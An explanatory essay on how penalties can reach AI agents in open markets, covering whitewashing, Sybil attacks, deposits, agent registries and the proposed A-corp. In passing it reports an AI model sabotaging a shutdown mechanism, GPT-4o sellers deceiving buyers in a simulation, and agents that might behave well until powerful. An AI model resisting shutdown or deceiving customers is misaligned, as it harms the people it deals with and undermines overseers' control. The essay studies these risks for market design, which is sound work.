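# Cheap identities, whitewashing and bonded deposits: how to make a penalty reach a misbehaving agent

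## Why a penalty fails when the offender can return under a new name

Participants in online markets, forums, file-sharing networks and payment systems deal with one another under an identity, which may be a name, an account or a cryptographic key. The record of a participant's conduct attaches to that identity. When a participant cheats, the operators can mark down the record, close the account or take money out of it. These sanctions all fall on the identity, and whether they also hurt the person or company behind it depends on how hard it is to drop that identity and get another. In an open system, which anyone may join without permission, doing so is usually easy.

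Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retold a 1998 report about a woman who joined an online eating-disorder group with invented stories of illness and abuse. The members found her out and drove her away. She then joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her, and moved on to another. Each group enforced its rules, but she could get around a ban simply by choosing a new name. The auction site eBay addressed part of this problem by carrying users' old feedback over when they changed their names. Friedman and Resnick doubted that this would achieve much, since a user could register again with a new email address and no trace of the earlier comments.

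AI agents make new identities even cheaper. An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little human supervision, and some agents now do paid work and buy services from one another. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that starts the agent, pays for it or controls it, can copy the program at will and register every copy under its own name. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain in common), has let anyone do this since January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by the middle of May. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, report more than 550,000 identities across blockchain-based agent markets by October. Xiong and colleagues also found that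 446 batch transactions on Ethereum itself created 15,607 agents, almost half of all the agents there, and that the largest batch held 182. Most of these names have no working agent behind them, since only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file that listed a service. The totals therefore don't measure how many agents are working, or how many misbehave, but they do show how easily an operator can get a new name.

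### From the offence to the loss

A penalty deters only if someone notices the offence, can tie it to an identity, and can make the owner of that identity lose something as a result. Cryptography has made it easy to tie an act to an identity, but the other two conditions must still be met.

The operator of an agent that signs its messages generates a pair of numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that everyone may see. Anyone can check a signature against the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce one. Suppose the agent signs a promise to deliver a particular file, takes payment, and then signs and delivers a different file. The customer now has two contradictory messages and can prove that both were signed with the same key. But the key's holder can delete it, generate another in a fraction of a second and start trading again, with no mathematical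 link between the old key and the new one. The customer's proof leads to a penalty only if something valuable is tied to the old key, such as money the holder cannot withdraw in time or customers who will not follow the holder to the new key.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains that an identifier made from a public key is unforgeable and persistent, so others can recognise its holder from one exchange to the next. It is not distinct, because nothing about two such identifiers shows that they belong to different parties. Most earlier research on electronic identity, Douceur noted, had focused on persistence and unforgeability. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) draws a similar distinction for agent registries, between protocol identity and economic identity. A registry such as ERC-8004 supplies a protocol identity, which is a stable identifier with an address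 that controls it, but not a lasting tie to anybody who would have to pay for the agent's misconduct.

Even an agent's protocol identity can change owners, because the ERC-8004 standard published by Ethereum makes it a token that the owner can transfer. A buyer can therefore acquire a spotless record without earning it, and a sanction imposed on the token after the sale falls on the buyer.

### Whitewashing and Sybil attacks

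Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, studied it in networks whose users exchange files directly between their own computers and are tempted to download without sharing. Such a network can punish free-riders with degraded service, but they can escape the punishment by leaving and rejoining under a new name. Users have a reason to whitewash wherever a new account gets better terms than an old one with a bad record. Yang and Zhang, in *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, studied a file-sharing system built and run by an academic research team, with rules to reward people who contributed. They found that the rules worked in general but also encouraged the more selfish users to whitewash their accounts.

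In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate participants by running many identities at once. Douceur was worried about systems that rely on redundancy for protection. A user who stores copies of a file with five strangers is protected if one of them is dishonest, but not if all five are the same party. He argued that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, no large system can rule out such attacks under realistic conditions. Without that authority, two strangers can show that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles within the same short time limit. Even then, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can pass for ten participants, and computers differ greatly in power.

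The tests also have to be simultaneous. If the system tests newcomers one at a time, a single machine can solve one puzzle, gain admission, and then solve the next, collecting any number of identities. The result also applies to punishment, though Douceur was not writing about it. A test of computing power at admission ties up the newcomer's resources only while the test lasts, so a banned participant can use all of them again when it returns.

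Cheap identities make both whitewashing and Sybil attacks possible. Yang and Zhang describe whitewashing as a variation of the Sybil attack, but the two do different damage and need different defences. Whitewashing lets a participant escape punishment for past conduct, while a Sybil attack corrupts anything that relies on counting participants, such as votes, reviews or backup copies. A limit of one live account per person stops Sybil attacks, but it doesn't stop whitewashing if a banned user may open a replacement. A $300 charge on every new account makes whitewashing expensive, but an attacker who expects to make $400 from each account still profits from running fifty.

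Sybil attacks can also make whitewashing cheaper, because an operator who has abandoned a bad name can use other wallets to post good reviews of the new one. The ERC-8004 contract stops an agent's owner, or an operator the owner has authorised, from reviewing the agent. But it checks only the reviewer's address, so an owner can put a little money into a fresh wallet and review from there. Xiong and colleagues found that, among agents with scores on a 100-point scale, the median agent needed one extra top score to lift its average past 90. The transaction fee for that review was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. They also traced who had first funded each reviewer's wallet, and flagged 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers on the three blockchains as likely members of coordinated groups. Shared funding is circumstantial evidence, and the true shares may well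 differ. The standard itself warns against relying on unfiltered averages, but fake reviews can still help an operator where buyers do so anyway.

### When misbehaviour stops paying

A participant who is thinking of cheating can compare what the offence would bring with what it would cost on average. Misbehaviour does not pay when

p × (R + f × B) ≥ G

G is the gain, the extra money that the offence brings compared with honest dealing, and p is the chance that the market notices the offence and pins it on the right identity. R is the re-entry loss, which is everything an excluded participant loses by starting again, including fees, time, and the income that a new account does not yet earn. B is the deposit, also called a bond or stake, which a participant locks up in advance and forfeits if the market finds that it has misbehaved. B is zero if the market asks for no deposit, and f is the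 share of the deposit that the market takes, between 0 and 1.

An offender gains G whether or not the market catches it, but if caught it loses R and the forfeited part of the deposit, f × B. On average the offence is worth G − p × (R + f × B), and the condition is that this is zero or less.

Note that the offender keeps G even when the market catches it. A shoplifter who has to hand back the goods is in a weaker position. If the market could always recover the gain from the offenders it caught, an offender would enjoy G only when it escaped, and a smaller penalty would do. With even odds of detection, the loss must be twice the gain if the offender keeps the money, and only equal to the gain if it does not. The harsher assumption suits many agent markets. Under x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for things over the web, a direct payment reaches the agent at once, as Xiong and colleagues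 describe, and the money may be far away before anyone complains. (Escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the work is done, is a different case.)

Signatures can bring p close to 1, at least for offences that leave signed evidence. But if the holder of a signing key has no deposit and can replace the key for nothing, the bracket is zero, so the product is zero even when detection is certain.

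Gatta and colleagues use a similar payoff, in which an agent that cheats its customers gets the value it can steal, minus the forfeited part of its stake and a re-entry cost. They treat the forfeiture as certain, whereas the condition above gives it probability p, and they follow the agent's reputation and income over time, which the condition summarizes as R. Their re-entry cost covers much more than the fee for a new registration, because the agent also has to rebuild demand for its services. They point out that a good reputation gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but also more to steal, because it brings more business. G therefore tends to grow with trust, and a penalty that deters a small trader may not deter the same trader a year later.

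As a running example, suppose an AI agent does small jobs in an online market for $10 each. One job lets it steal $500, and the market would catch it four times out of five, so G is $500 and p is 0.8. Registering a new account costs 5 cents, but customers are wary of new accounts, so a new account earns nothing on its first 30 jobs. Starting again would cost the agent 30 × $10 in lost earnings plus the 5 cents, so R is about $300. The market has not yet decided whether to ask for a deposit or how large it should be.

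Nearly all of that R is lost income. The registration fee, which people tend to quote when they call identities cheap, accounts for 5 cents of it. Anything that shortens the run of 30 unpaid jobs, such as a few bought reviews, reduces R even if the fee stays the same.

The condition assumes a party that cares about the loss, and no deposit or waiting period will deter one that doesn't. Friedman and Resnick allowed for a few malicious players who like to see others suffer. There is some evidence that the assumption can hold for AI agents. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shop in which copies of GPT-4o, by now an old model, played both sellers and buyers. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. When only ratings restrained them, sellers misdescribed their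 goods. Deception fell when sellers could back a listing with money in escrow, which a buyer could claim if the goods were not as advertised. The sellers' objective was profit, so the experiment supports the assumption for agents that pursue profit. It has little bearing on an agent that misbehaves because of a fault or because an outsider has taken control of it. In those cases a financial loss can work only through the operator, if it works at all.

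A market can make its penalties more effective in several ways. It can direct them at something harder to replace than a running copy of a program, such as the operator. It can raise R by imposing fees or poor terms on every newcomer, a burden that Friedman and Resnick proved to be largely unavoidable where names are free. It can require a deposit large enough to make up whatever R leaves uncovered, hold it until offences have had time to come to light, and take it automatically where software can prove the offence, as some blockchains do with the stakes of the computers that run them. It can admit only holders of a credential limited to one per person or organisation, so that an offender has no second name to return under. It can require records that trace an agent to its operator, whom a court or a contract may be able to hold to account. Where no penalty is likely to work, it can limit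 how much any participant can take, as Zhang and colleagues do by capping the payments that honest agents have at risk at any one time.

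## Choosing what to punish: a running copy, a model, an account or an operator

An AI agent consists of several parts that its operator can replace one at a time. A running copy, or instance, is a single execution of the program and may last only seconds. It runs on model weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Agents that work over long periods also read back a stored memory of past conversations, notes and instructions. The agent deals with the market through an account or key, and the operator controls all of this. When a human trader cheats, a ban covers the person's body, memory and reputation together, but a market that wants to punish an agent has to choose whether to penalize the running copy, the model, the account or the operator.

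Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that an agent may combine a base model from one company with further training from another and data from a third, and that when the combination does harm it can be hard to say who is responsible.

The right choice also depends on the purpose of the penalty. Removing a fault means withdrawing whichever component contains it, and nobody needs to feel a loss. Deterrence requires taking something that matters to whoever decides how the agent behaves, so withdrawing defective weights may deter nobody even when it is the right way to remove a fault.

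| What the market bans | What a replacement costs | What survives | Who else the ban hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Seconds of computing time | Weights, memory, key, money, operator | Customers with a job in progress |
| Model weights | Little for an operator who can switch models; a great deal for the developer | Memory, key, money, operator, and perhaps the agent's character | Everyone else who uses the model |
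| Stored memory | Nothing if the operator kept a backup; otherwise the time it takes to build up again | Weights, key, money, operator | Customers whose records it holds |
| Account or key | The registration fee, plus income that a new account does not yet earn | Weights, memory, operator, money already withdrawn | Honest copies that share the account; anyone who bought it after the offence |
| Operator | A great deal for a person; little for a company whose owner can form another | Weights that others can run, money moved out of reach | Staff, and customers of the operator's honest agents |

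An operator who misuses a model's weights usually didn't pay to train them, so banning the weights doesn't make the operator lose that investment. Weights still look like the natural target because people speak of "the model" as the actor and because no other component is as expensive to make. *The Pando Problem* adds that a model's character is separable from its weights. The same weights can support a polite assistant and a swindler, so a ban on the weights punishes both. With enough saved conversations, someone could probably train a different model to reproduce the swindler, though the essay reports no test of this.

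Leibo and colleagues make better use of the cost of producing weights. Only a few identifiable companies train the large base models, so those companies could refuse to run any agent that lacks a valid credential or appears on a list of sanctioned agents. This works for models that the developer runs on its own servers, but if the developer has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without permission.

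If the penalty is a ban on stored memory, the operator can promise to erase that memory, but outsiders cannot check whether a backup exists.

### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish thin from thick identity. A thin identity links an AI's action to a human who may be held responsible for it, much as a bank's customer checks link a payment to a person. A thick identity identifies the AI actor itself, as a lasting unit with stable and coherent goals. That unit might be one running copy or hundreds of copies of several companies' models working together.

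They think the law will need both. The human behind an agent may be dead, penniless or in another country. Even a careful and solvent operator can't review every decision an agent makes, because doing so would cancel the benefit of having the agent. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law may hold Walmart responsible if a manager ordered the crime or could easily have prevented it, but it also punishes the employee, who knows his own plans and can prevent the murder simply by not committing it.

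Others would penalize only humans and companies. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that AI systems have no legal personality under current law and cannot bear liability, so it treats the agent as an "evidentiary bridge" to the people and companies behind it. For example, if the agent logged an action as high-risk, that is strong evidence that whoever deployed it should have known of the danger. This approach avoids having to decide where one AI actor ends and another begins.

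The two sides differ over how much of the harm a human could have prevented. Arbel and colleagues hold that making the human pay deters nothing where prevention was impracticable. This seems to overlook that an operator who must pay for every theft, whether or not they were at fault, has a reason to deploy fewer agents or choose more reliable ones. An operator who can't pay or can't be found has no such reason, so the case for penalizing the agent directly is strongest there.

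To reach a misbehaving agent, a penalty has to fall on every copy that shares its goals. Arbel and colleagues explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty will carry on. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty her own savings before a court can seize them, so only a penalty on both will work. Whether a market should treat 20 copies as one agent or as 20 therefore depends on whether they pursue one goal or each pursue their own.

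There is a little evidence on whether models treat their copies' interests as their own. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that the machine held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. They may be right, but such a prompt may also just push a model towards a familiar story about machines that want to live. *The Pando Problem* cautions that these systems behave so differently in different contexts that people tend to overestimate how stable their goals are.

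Arbel and colleagues don't claim that anyone can determine an agent's goals by inspecting it. Agents split into swarms and work with models from other companies, and operators gradually replace an agent's weights and instructions until little of the original is left. Two copies can also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### A company that holds the resources

They propose creating a unit outside the machine and letting the AIs sort themselves into it. This unit, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, is a registered company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners must disclose who they are, and a change of owner takes effect only when it enters a public record.

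When an owner forms an A-corp, an AI manager receives the company's private key. The manager can issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AIs. For example, one copy may read the company's settings and another may spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the token against a public registry and doesn't need to know which AI is using it. Anything an AI does under a valid token counts as the company's act. The company can't argue that a copy exceeded its instructions, because the law recognises no one within the company who could be blamed instead.

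Arbel and colleagues argue that this produces a thick identity because of what they call the resource constraint thesis. An AI needs resources to achieve any goal, above all computing power, without which it can't run. If the A-corp holds those resources and a court can take them, whichever AI controls the key has a reason to keep the company out of trouble. It also has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since any other AI might squander the assets or commit an offence for which the company pays. Some managers will misjudge whom to trust, and their companies will lose their money and fail. The surviving companies will be those whose AIs share the same goals.

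The first half of this, that an AI pursuing a goal will protect the assets it needs, assumes only that the agent responds to costs. The second half, about survival, needs a stronger assumption, because failure only weeds out companies that are trying to last. A company formed for a single theft isn't, and if it pays out the proceeds and collapses, it has done what its controller wanted.

Arbel and colleagues reply to several objections:

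- Some readers will say that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, which AIs may not. They answer that they need only goal-directed behaviour, and that an agent which adjusts its route when a tool becomes slow or expensive will also adjust when the law makes a route expensive. This meets the point about feelings. It does less to meet the worry in *The Pando Problem*, that the goals themselves may shift from one context to the next.

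- An AI might behave well until it is powerful enough not to need to, and an A-corp would help it gather the means. They answer that the company's assets would at least sit where courts can see and seize them, that an AI with a lawful way to prosper gains less by going rogue, and that other A-corps would want to defend the order they trade under. The trouble is that courts act after the event, and an AI that waits for one decisive act may not mind losing the company.

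- A-corps might grow rich and leave humans with little power. Here the answer is that automation will enrich someone in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps, license them and keep them out of critical sectors. Whatever the merits, this bears on whether society should want A-corps and hardly at all on whether penalties would hold.

- The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban companies run by algorithms, partly because they could move to whichever country regulates least. Arbel and colleagues would make registration a condition of access to American markets and to computing power.

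### When the owner forms another A-corp

None of these replies deals with an owner who abandons a punished A-corp and registers a new one. The article promises an answer on "criminal evasion through identity-switching", but its chapter of objections does not contain one. The closest it comes is a footnote pointing out that registration and capital cost money, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. That is a fair reason to doubt that owners will run thousands of A-corps at once, but an offender needs only one new A-corp to escape a penalty.

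In the running example, with its $500 theft and 80% chance of detection, whether the theft pays depends on how much money stays in the A-corp. Suppose the agent works through an A-corp that holds $1,000, and forming a new one costs $100. Adding the $300 of lost income makes R $400. If the $1,000 stays in the company until a court takes it, the expected loss is 0.8 × ($400 + $1,000) = $1,120, and the theft does not pay. If the owner withdraws the $1,000 as a dividend first, the expected loss is 0.8 × $400 = $320, and the theft leaves the owner $180 ahead on average. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that an owner who disliked an AI's plans could take out all the assets and wind the company up, and they set no minimum that has to stay in.

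Whether the AI loses anything depends on whose purpose the theft served. If the AI stole for a purpose of its own, the owner has little reason to set it up again, so losing the company ends its project. The proposal was designed for this case, and it works here. If the theft served the owner, the owner can set up the same weights and memory with a new key and new capital, so a penalty on the old company achieves very little.

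Courts can already reverse transfers that a debtor made to cheat creditors. They can also make owners pay personally when a company had too little capital, when the owners mixed its money with their own, or when it served as a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps. But these remedies all fall on the human, so penalizing a dishonest owner depends on the thin identity, and the A-corp mainly contributes a public record of who the owner is.

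A fund that the owner could not withdraw would help more. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", named after the sum that a Roman slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of that sum. The modern version would be registered capital or insurance for each agent.

Argentina may become the first country to try something like this. Around the start of June 2026, its government sent the Senate a company-law bill that would create a new category, the automated company. According to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, such a company would answer for harm caused by its AI systems with its own assets, a limit that would favour an owner who had emptied the company. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues welcome the liability rule but object that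 the bill provides no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim may not be able to find the company to sue.

Accounts differ on the role humans would play in Argentina's proposed AI-run companies. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported in July that each company would need a human administrator, while iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who read the original text as allowing boards made up of AI agents. In August the leader of the governing party's senators announced an amendment to require identifiable, responsible humans, but the Senate has yet to settle the text. The amendment would supply a thin identity, but a further rule would still be needed to stop the same person from forming another company.

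### Inherited records and probation

An A-corp has a human owner on the register, but some agents may have no owner anyone can find. Leibo and colleagues imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They would borrow from maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it if the owners do not appear. A court could likewise seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. The comparison fits the capital but not the software, because other copies of a program can keep trading after one is seized, whereas a ship held in one port can't trade in another.

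Leibo and colleagues compare a sanctioned agent that clones itself to a "phoenix company", whose owners close an indebted firm and carry on the business in a new one. So they propose that a new agent should not always start with a clean record. A registrar could refuse new agents from an operator under sanction, or admit them only on probation. In a stricter version, each new agent inherits its creator's reputation and needs a supervisor, an organisation and a group of peers to accept it. If it then does harm, the supervisor may face extra monitoring and the peers may go on probation too.

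This closes the gap that the A-corp leaves open, provided the registrar knows who the creator is. The second company inherits the first one's record, so the owner gains much less by forming it. But a new agent that has done nothing wrong may suffer for a parent's offence, and peers who fear a shared penalty may turn away honest newcomers.

Probation for agents with a bad lineage depends on a reliable link between each agent and its creator. Leibo and colleagues note that blockchains can permanently record the address that created each agent, but an address is only another key. A creator with a bad record can pay for the new agent from a fresh wallet, or through a company that hides its owner, and the registry will then list the agent with no parent. Leibo and colleagues expect hidden control to be common. Probation therefore works only if agents of unknown lineage face terms at least as strict,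 since otherwise creators would gain by hiding their connection.

### Twenty copies and one theft

Suppose the operator in the running example makes 20 copies of its agent, and each copy has its own account and has finished its 30 unpaid jobs. One copy steals $500 from a customer, and the operator deletes it the same evening. The market has signed messages that tie the theft to that copy's account.

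If the market punishes running copies, it has nothing left to punish once the copy that committed the theft has been deleted. The other 19 copies have the same weights, memory and instructions, so if any of those caused the theft, the cause remains. Deleting the copy may also have destroyed the logs that would show whether the operator should have foreseen the theft.

A ban on the weights would stop the other 19 copies only until the operator switched to another model, and it would also stop every honest operator who uses the same weights. It would make sense only if tests showed that the model steals in the same situation no matter who runs it. Erasing the memory would help if a harmful instruction had entered it before the copying, because all 20 copies would have inherited that instruction, but the market would have to take the operator's word that it had erased the memory.

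Closing the thief's account costs the operator at most $300, the cost of replacing it. With an 80% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $240 against a gain of $500, and the other 19 copies could take over the thief's jobs in the meantime. Closing all 20 accounts would cost the operator about $6,000, or $4,800 on average given the 80% chance of being caught, which is more than enough to outweigh the gain. But the market would need to know that the accounts belong to one operator, and the closures would interrupt the customers of 19 copies that did nothing wrong. If all the copies had worked through one account, a ban would have stopped them all, but the operator would have needed only one run of 30 unpaid jobs to replace it, again costing about $300, and 20 copies could finish those very quickly.

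A fine on the operator needs to be only $625, since 0.8 × $625 = $500. The honest copies can keep working, and the fine still applies if the thief has been deleted. But the market has to find the operator, and the operator has to be able to pay. If the 20 copies had acted through an A-corp, the market could trace the thief's token to the company even after the copy was deleted. It could then collect the $625 without finding anyone, as long as the owner had left that much in the company.

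## Testing whether it pays to misbehave and start again

A market that cannot fine the operator has to rely on what an offender loses by opening a new account. Its designers should check whether that loss is already large enough before they add fees, deposits or identity checks. Without a deposit, the condition p × (R + f × B) ≥ G simplifies to p × R ≥ G, so an auditor only has to estimate p, R and G and check whether the inequality holds.

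### An audit in five steps

1. Estimate G, the gain. List the ways a participant could cheat and take the most profitable one, since that is the one an offender will choose. Add up everything a single account can reach at one moment, such as payments received in advance and customers' money in its care. Then subtract what the account would have earned from the same work done honestly.

2. Estimate p, the chance of being caught. Complaints are a poor guide, because some victims never notice. It is better to place test orders with known answers, or to recheck a random sample of finished jobs, and see how many of the frauds that turn up the market had already caught. Leave out any that the market noticed but could not pin on one account.

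3. Estimate R, the re-entry loss. Open some new accounts and follow their income until it matches that of an established account. The shortfall, added up over that time, plus fees and the cost of any checks, is R. Then look for shortcuts, because an offender will take the cheapest way back. It may buy reviews, prepare a spare account before it cheats, or buy an established account from someone else.

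4. Compare p × R with G. Do this separately for new, middling and long-established accounts, because both R and G change as a record grows.

5. Repeat the comparison with the least favourable values that are still plausible. If the verdict changes, the market can't rely on re-entry loss alone.

In the running example, p × R is 0.8 × $300 = $240 and G is $500, so the theft pays. The thief ends up $260 ahead on average and can steal again once the next account has finished its 30 unpaid jobs.

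### Which estimate decides the answer

The gap between $240 and $500 is wide, but some of the estimates behind it matter much more than others. Changing one estimate at a time until the theft stops paying shows which ones matter most.

| Estimate | Value in the example | Value at which theft stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the theft | $500 | $240 |
| Chance of being caught | 80% | None: certain detection would still cost the thief only $300 |
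| Unpaid jobs on a new account | 30 | 63 |
| Registration fee | 5 cents | $325 |

Better detection can't make theft unprofitable in this market, because the thief stands to lose less than it steals. The number of unpaid jobs can change whether theft pays, but it is the hardest figure to estimate. Fees and job prices are easy to look up, while the number of unpaid jobs depends on how wary customers are and how easily an offender can fool them. If a few bought reviews cut that number from 30 to 3, R falls to $30 and the expected loss to $24. If customers required 100 unpaid jobs before paying, the expected loss would be $800 and the theft would not pay.

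The figure of $300 also assumes that the agent gives up a paid $10 job for every unpaid one, as a fully booked human trader would. An agent that can run a second copy of itself may not have to, because the old account can keep earning while the copy does the 30 unpaid jobs on a new one. Re-entry then costs only the computing time. If that comes to $1 a job, R is about $30, and the operator can have the new account ready before the theft. An auditor should therefore ask how much income the operator gives up by doing the unpaid jobs, which may be far less than their market price.

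The registration fee is usually the smallest part of R because it pays for an entry in a register, while the lost income depends on how long strangers take to trust a newcomer. The fee matters on its own only where newcomers earn as much as everyone else, because no income is lost there. An auditor should also make sure to use the fee for registering an agent. The fees of a few cents or less that Xiong and colleagues report for the ERC-8004 registries are for posting a review. Registering an agent is a separate transaction that creates a token, and its cost has to come from the records of recent registrations. Mixing up the two would hardly change this verdict, though, because R would rise by less than half a percent if registration cost a dollar instead of 5 cents.

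### A record worth keeping and worth cashing in

The audit requires separate comparisons because a good record raises both R and G. Gatta and colleagues work out which grows faster.

In the model, an agent's record has two parts. The reputation level, F, is its average rating, and the maturity, M, is the amount of recent evidence behind that rating. Both run from 0 to 1. An agent with two perfect reviews has a high F and a low M. Together they determine v, the business that customers bring in each period. In the numerical version, v is the square root of F × M. Business grows with either part, a better rating brings in more when M is high, and an agent with a zero on either part gets no customers.

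In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. If it works honestly it keeps a fee, which is 6% of its business in the baseline case, and decides how much to spend on quality. Better work earns better ratings, and the record drifts towards them:

new F = (1 − λ) × F + λ × latest rating

new M = (1 − ρ) × M + ρ × current activity

Here λ and ρ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how quickly the record changes. If the agent steals, it takes 70% of the business it is handling, pays a reset cost of 0.05, and begins the next period with both F and M at 0.01. With no deposit, it is choosing between two sums:

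- stealing now: 0.70 × v − 0.05 + β × (value of the fresh start)
- staying honest: 0.06 × v − cost of quality + β × (value of the updated record)

The discount factor β is what a dollar next period is worth today. The value of any record is the larger of the two sums, so the last term in each already accounts for every later choice, including later thefts. Gatta and colleagues then draw every possible record as a point in a square, with F along one side and M along the other. Honesty is worth more in one region of the square and theft in the other, and the agent is indifferent on the boundary.

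Where records change very slowly, the boundary has a simple formula. A unit of business that stays for good yields 0.06 in fees every period, and the whole stream is worth 0.06 / (1 − β) today. A thief gets 0.70 from the same unit, once. If β is 0.95 the fees are worth 1.20, so every extra customer is another reason to stay honest. If β is 0.9 they are worth 0.60, and every extra customer is another reason to steal. The baseline numbers, put into the formula, give these totals:

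| Business per period (1 is the maximum) | Steal, β = 0.9 | Stay honest, β = 0.9 | Steal, β = 0.95 | Stay honest, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.240 |
| 0.45 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.540 |
| 1.0 | 0.655 | 0.600 | 0.661 | 1.200 |

The more patient agent never steals. The less patient one is honest while its business is small, because the reset cost would cancel most of what it could take, and starts stealing when its business passes about 45% of the maximum. An audit of young accounts alone would miss the theft. In this slow-moving case, the record barely changes, so the thief can't rebuild it and never gets its business back, but it steals anyway.

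Gatta and colleagues tie β to how often customers arrive, so β is closer to 1 when customers come more often. But an operator who plans to switch the agent off next month will probably act as if β were very low, however busy the agent is.

The same can happen in the running example. Suppose that a year of good work brings the agent $20 jobs instead of $10 ones, and that customers trust it with enough for a $1,500 theft. Thirty unpaid jobs would now cost it $600, so R has doubled, but G has tripled. The expected loss from stealing is $480, and the average profit has risen from $260 to $1,020.

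The model also distinguishes between a thief that must start again from scratch and one that carries on under its old name with a worse score. Carrying on is the milder penalty for an agent with a good record. If λ is 0.1, a theft lowers a perfect rating only to 0.9, and the agent keeps its long history. Gatta and colleagues prove that, other things equal, stealing is more attractive when the agent can carry on than when it must restart. Closing an account therefore deters theft more than lowering its score, provided the account was worth something.

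Their proof takes the outcome as given, but a real offender can often choose. It will keep its old name while the damaged record is worth more than a new one, and drop it when it isn't. So however harshly a market treats a bad record, the offender never has to accept anything worse than a newcomer's treatment plus the cost of becoming a newcomer.

For records that change faster, Gatta and colleagues solved the full problem numerically, on a grid of 300 values each for F, M and quality, and measured the share of the square where theft is worth more. That share was generally smaller when the thief had to start from scratch than when it kept a damaged record. It shrank as β rose, and a deposit generally shrank it too. With λ and ρ at 0.001, the computed boundary almost matches the one from the formula. As they raised both towards 0.2, the two boundaries moved apart, and temptation stopped rising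 steadily with the record. The simple threshold is therefore unreliable in a market where a few bad reviews can sink an account within days, and an auditor would have to simulate the choice.

An agent that never steals also adjusts its effort to its record. Its best level of effort rises with maturity but falls as its rating improves, because one more good review adds little to a score that is already high. An honest agent with a near-perfect rating can therefore be slightly careless.

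Gatta and colleagues chose the 70%, the 6% and the reset cost as illustrations, not measurements, and they leave fitting the model to market data for later work. Customers in the model respond to an agent's record by a fixed rule, so they never grow suspicious when it becomes tempting for the agent to steal and start again. A real audit can still compare the share of its business an agent can steal with the value today of its future fees. A market could estimate both from its own accounts.

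### How human sellers have behaved

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) offers some evidence, from the feedback histories of a group of eBay sellers, on whether human sellers run down a reputation and then leave. After a seller's first negative comment, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative comments arrived faster and did much less harm. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

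The drop in sales shows that a record can be worth money, so R was not zero on eBay. The pattern before exit fits whitewashing, but it also fits sellers who had decided to quit and stopped trying, or who took payment for goods they never meant to send. Feedback histories end when the account does, so they can't show whether the same person returned a week later with a clean record, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

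Laboratory experiments can settle part of this question, because the experimenter controls whether a new name is available. Wibral (2015), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, compared two markets that differed only in whether sellers could erase their ratings and start again as new sellers. When sellers could do this, they were less trustworthy and buyers trusted them less. Buyers were especially wary of sellers with no history, since they couldn't tell a real newcomer from a cheat who had just started over. The market did not collapse, and buyers who took the risk still gained on average. Easy re-entry seems to weaken a reputation system badly without destroying it, at least with the stakes and patience of laboratory participants.

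Wibral's result also affects how to measure R, because customers trust new accounts less as more cheats return. An R measured while whitewashing is rare may therefore be too low for a market where it has become common, and honest newcomers bear the increase.

### The agent registries under audit

There are fewer records of actual fraud in agent markets, but the ERC-8004 registries are public, so anyone can examine how much a name and a score are worth there. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains, from each registry's launch in late January or early February 2026 until 13 May. They then fetched the description file linked from each agent's entry.

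| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entry points to no file at all | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged by shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
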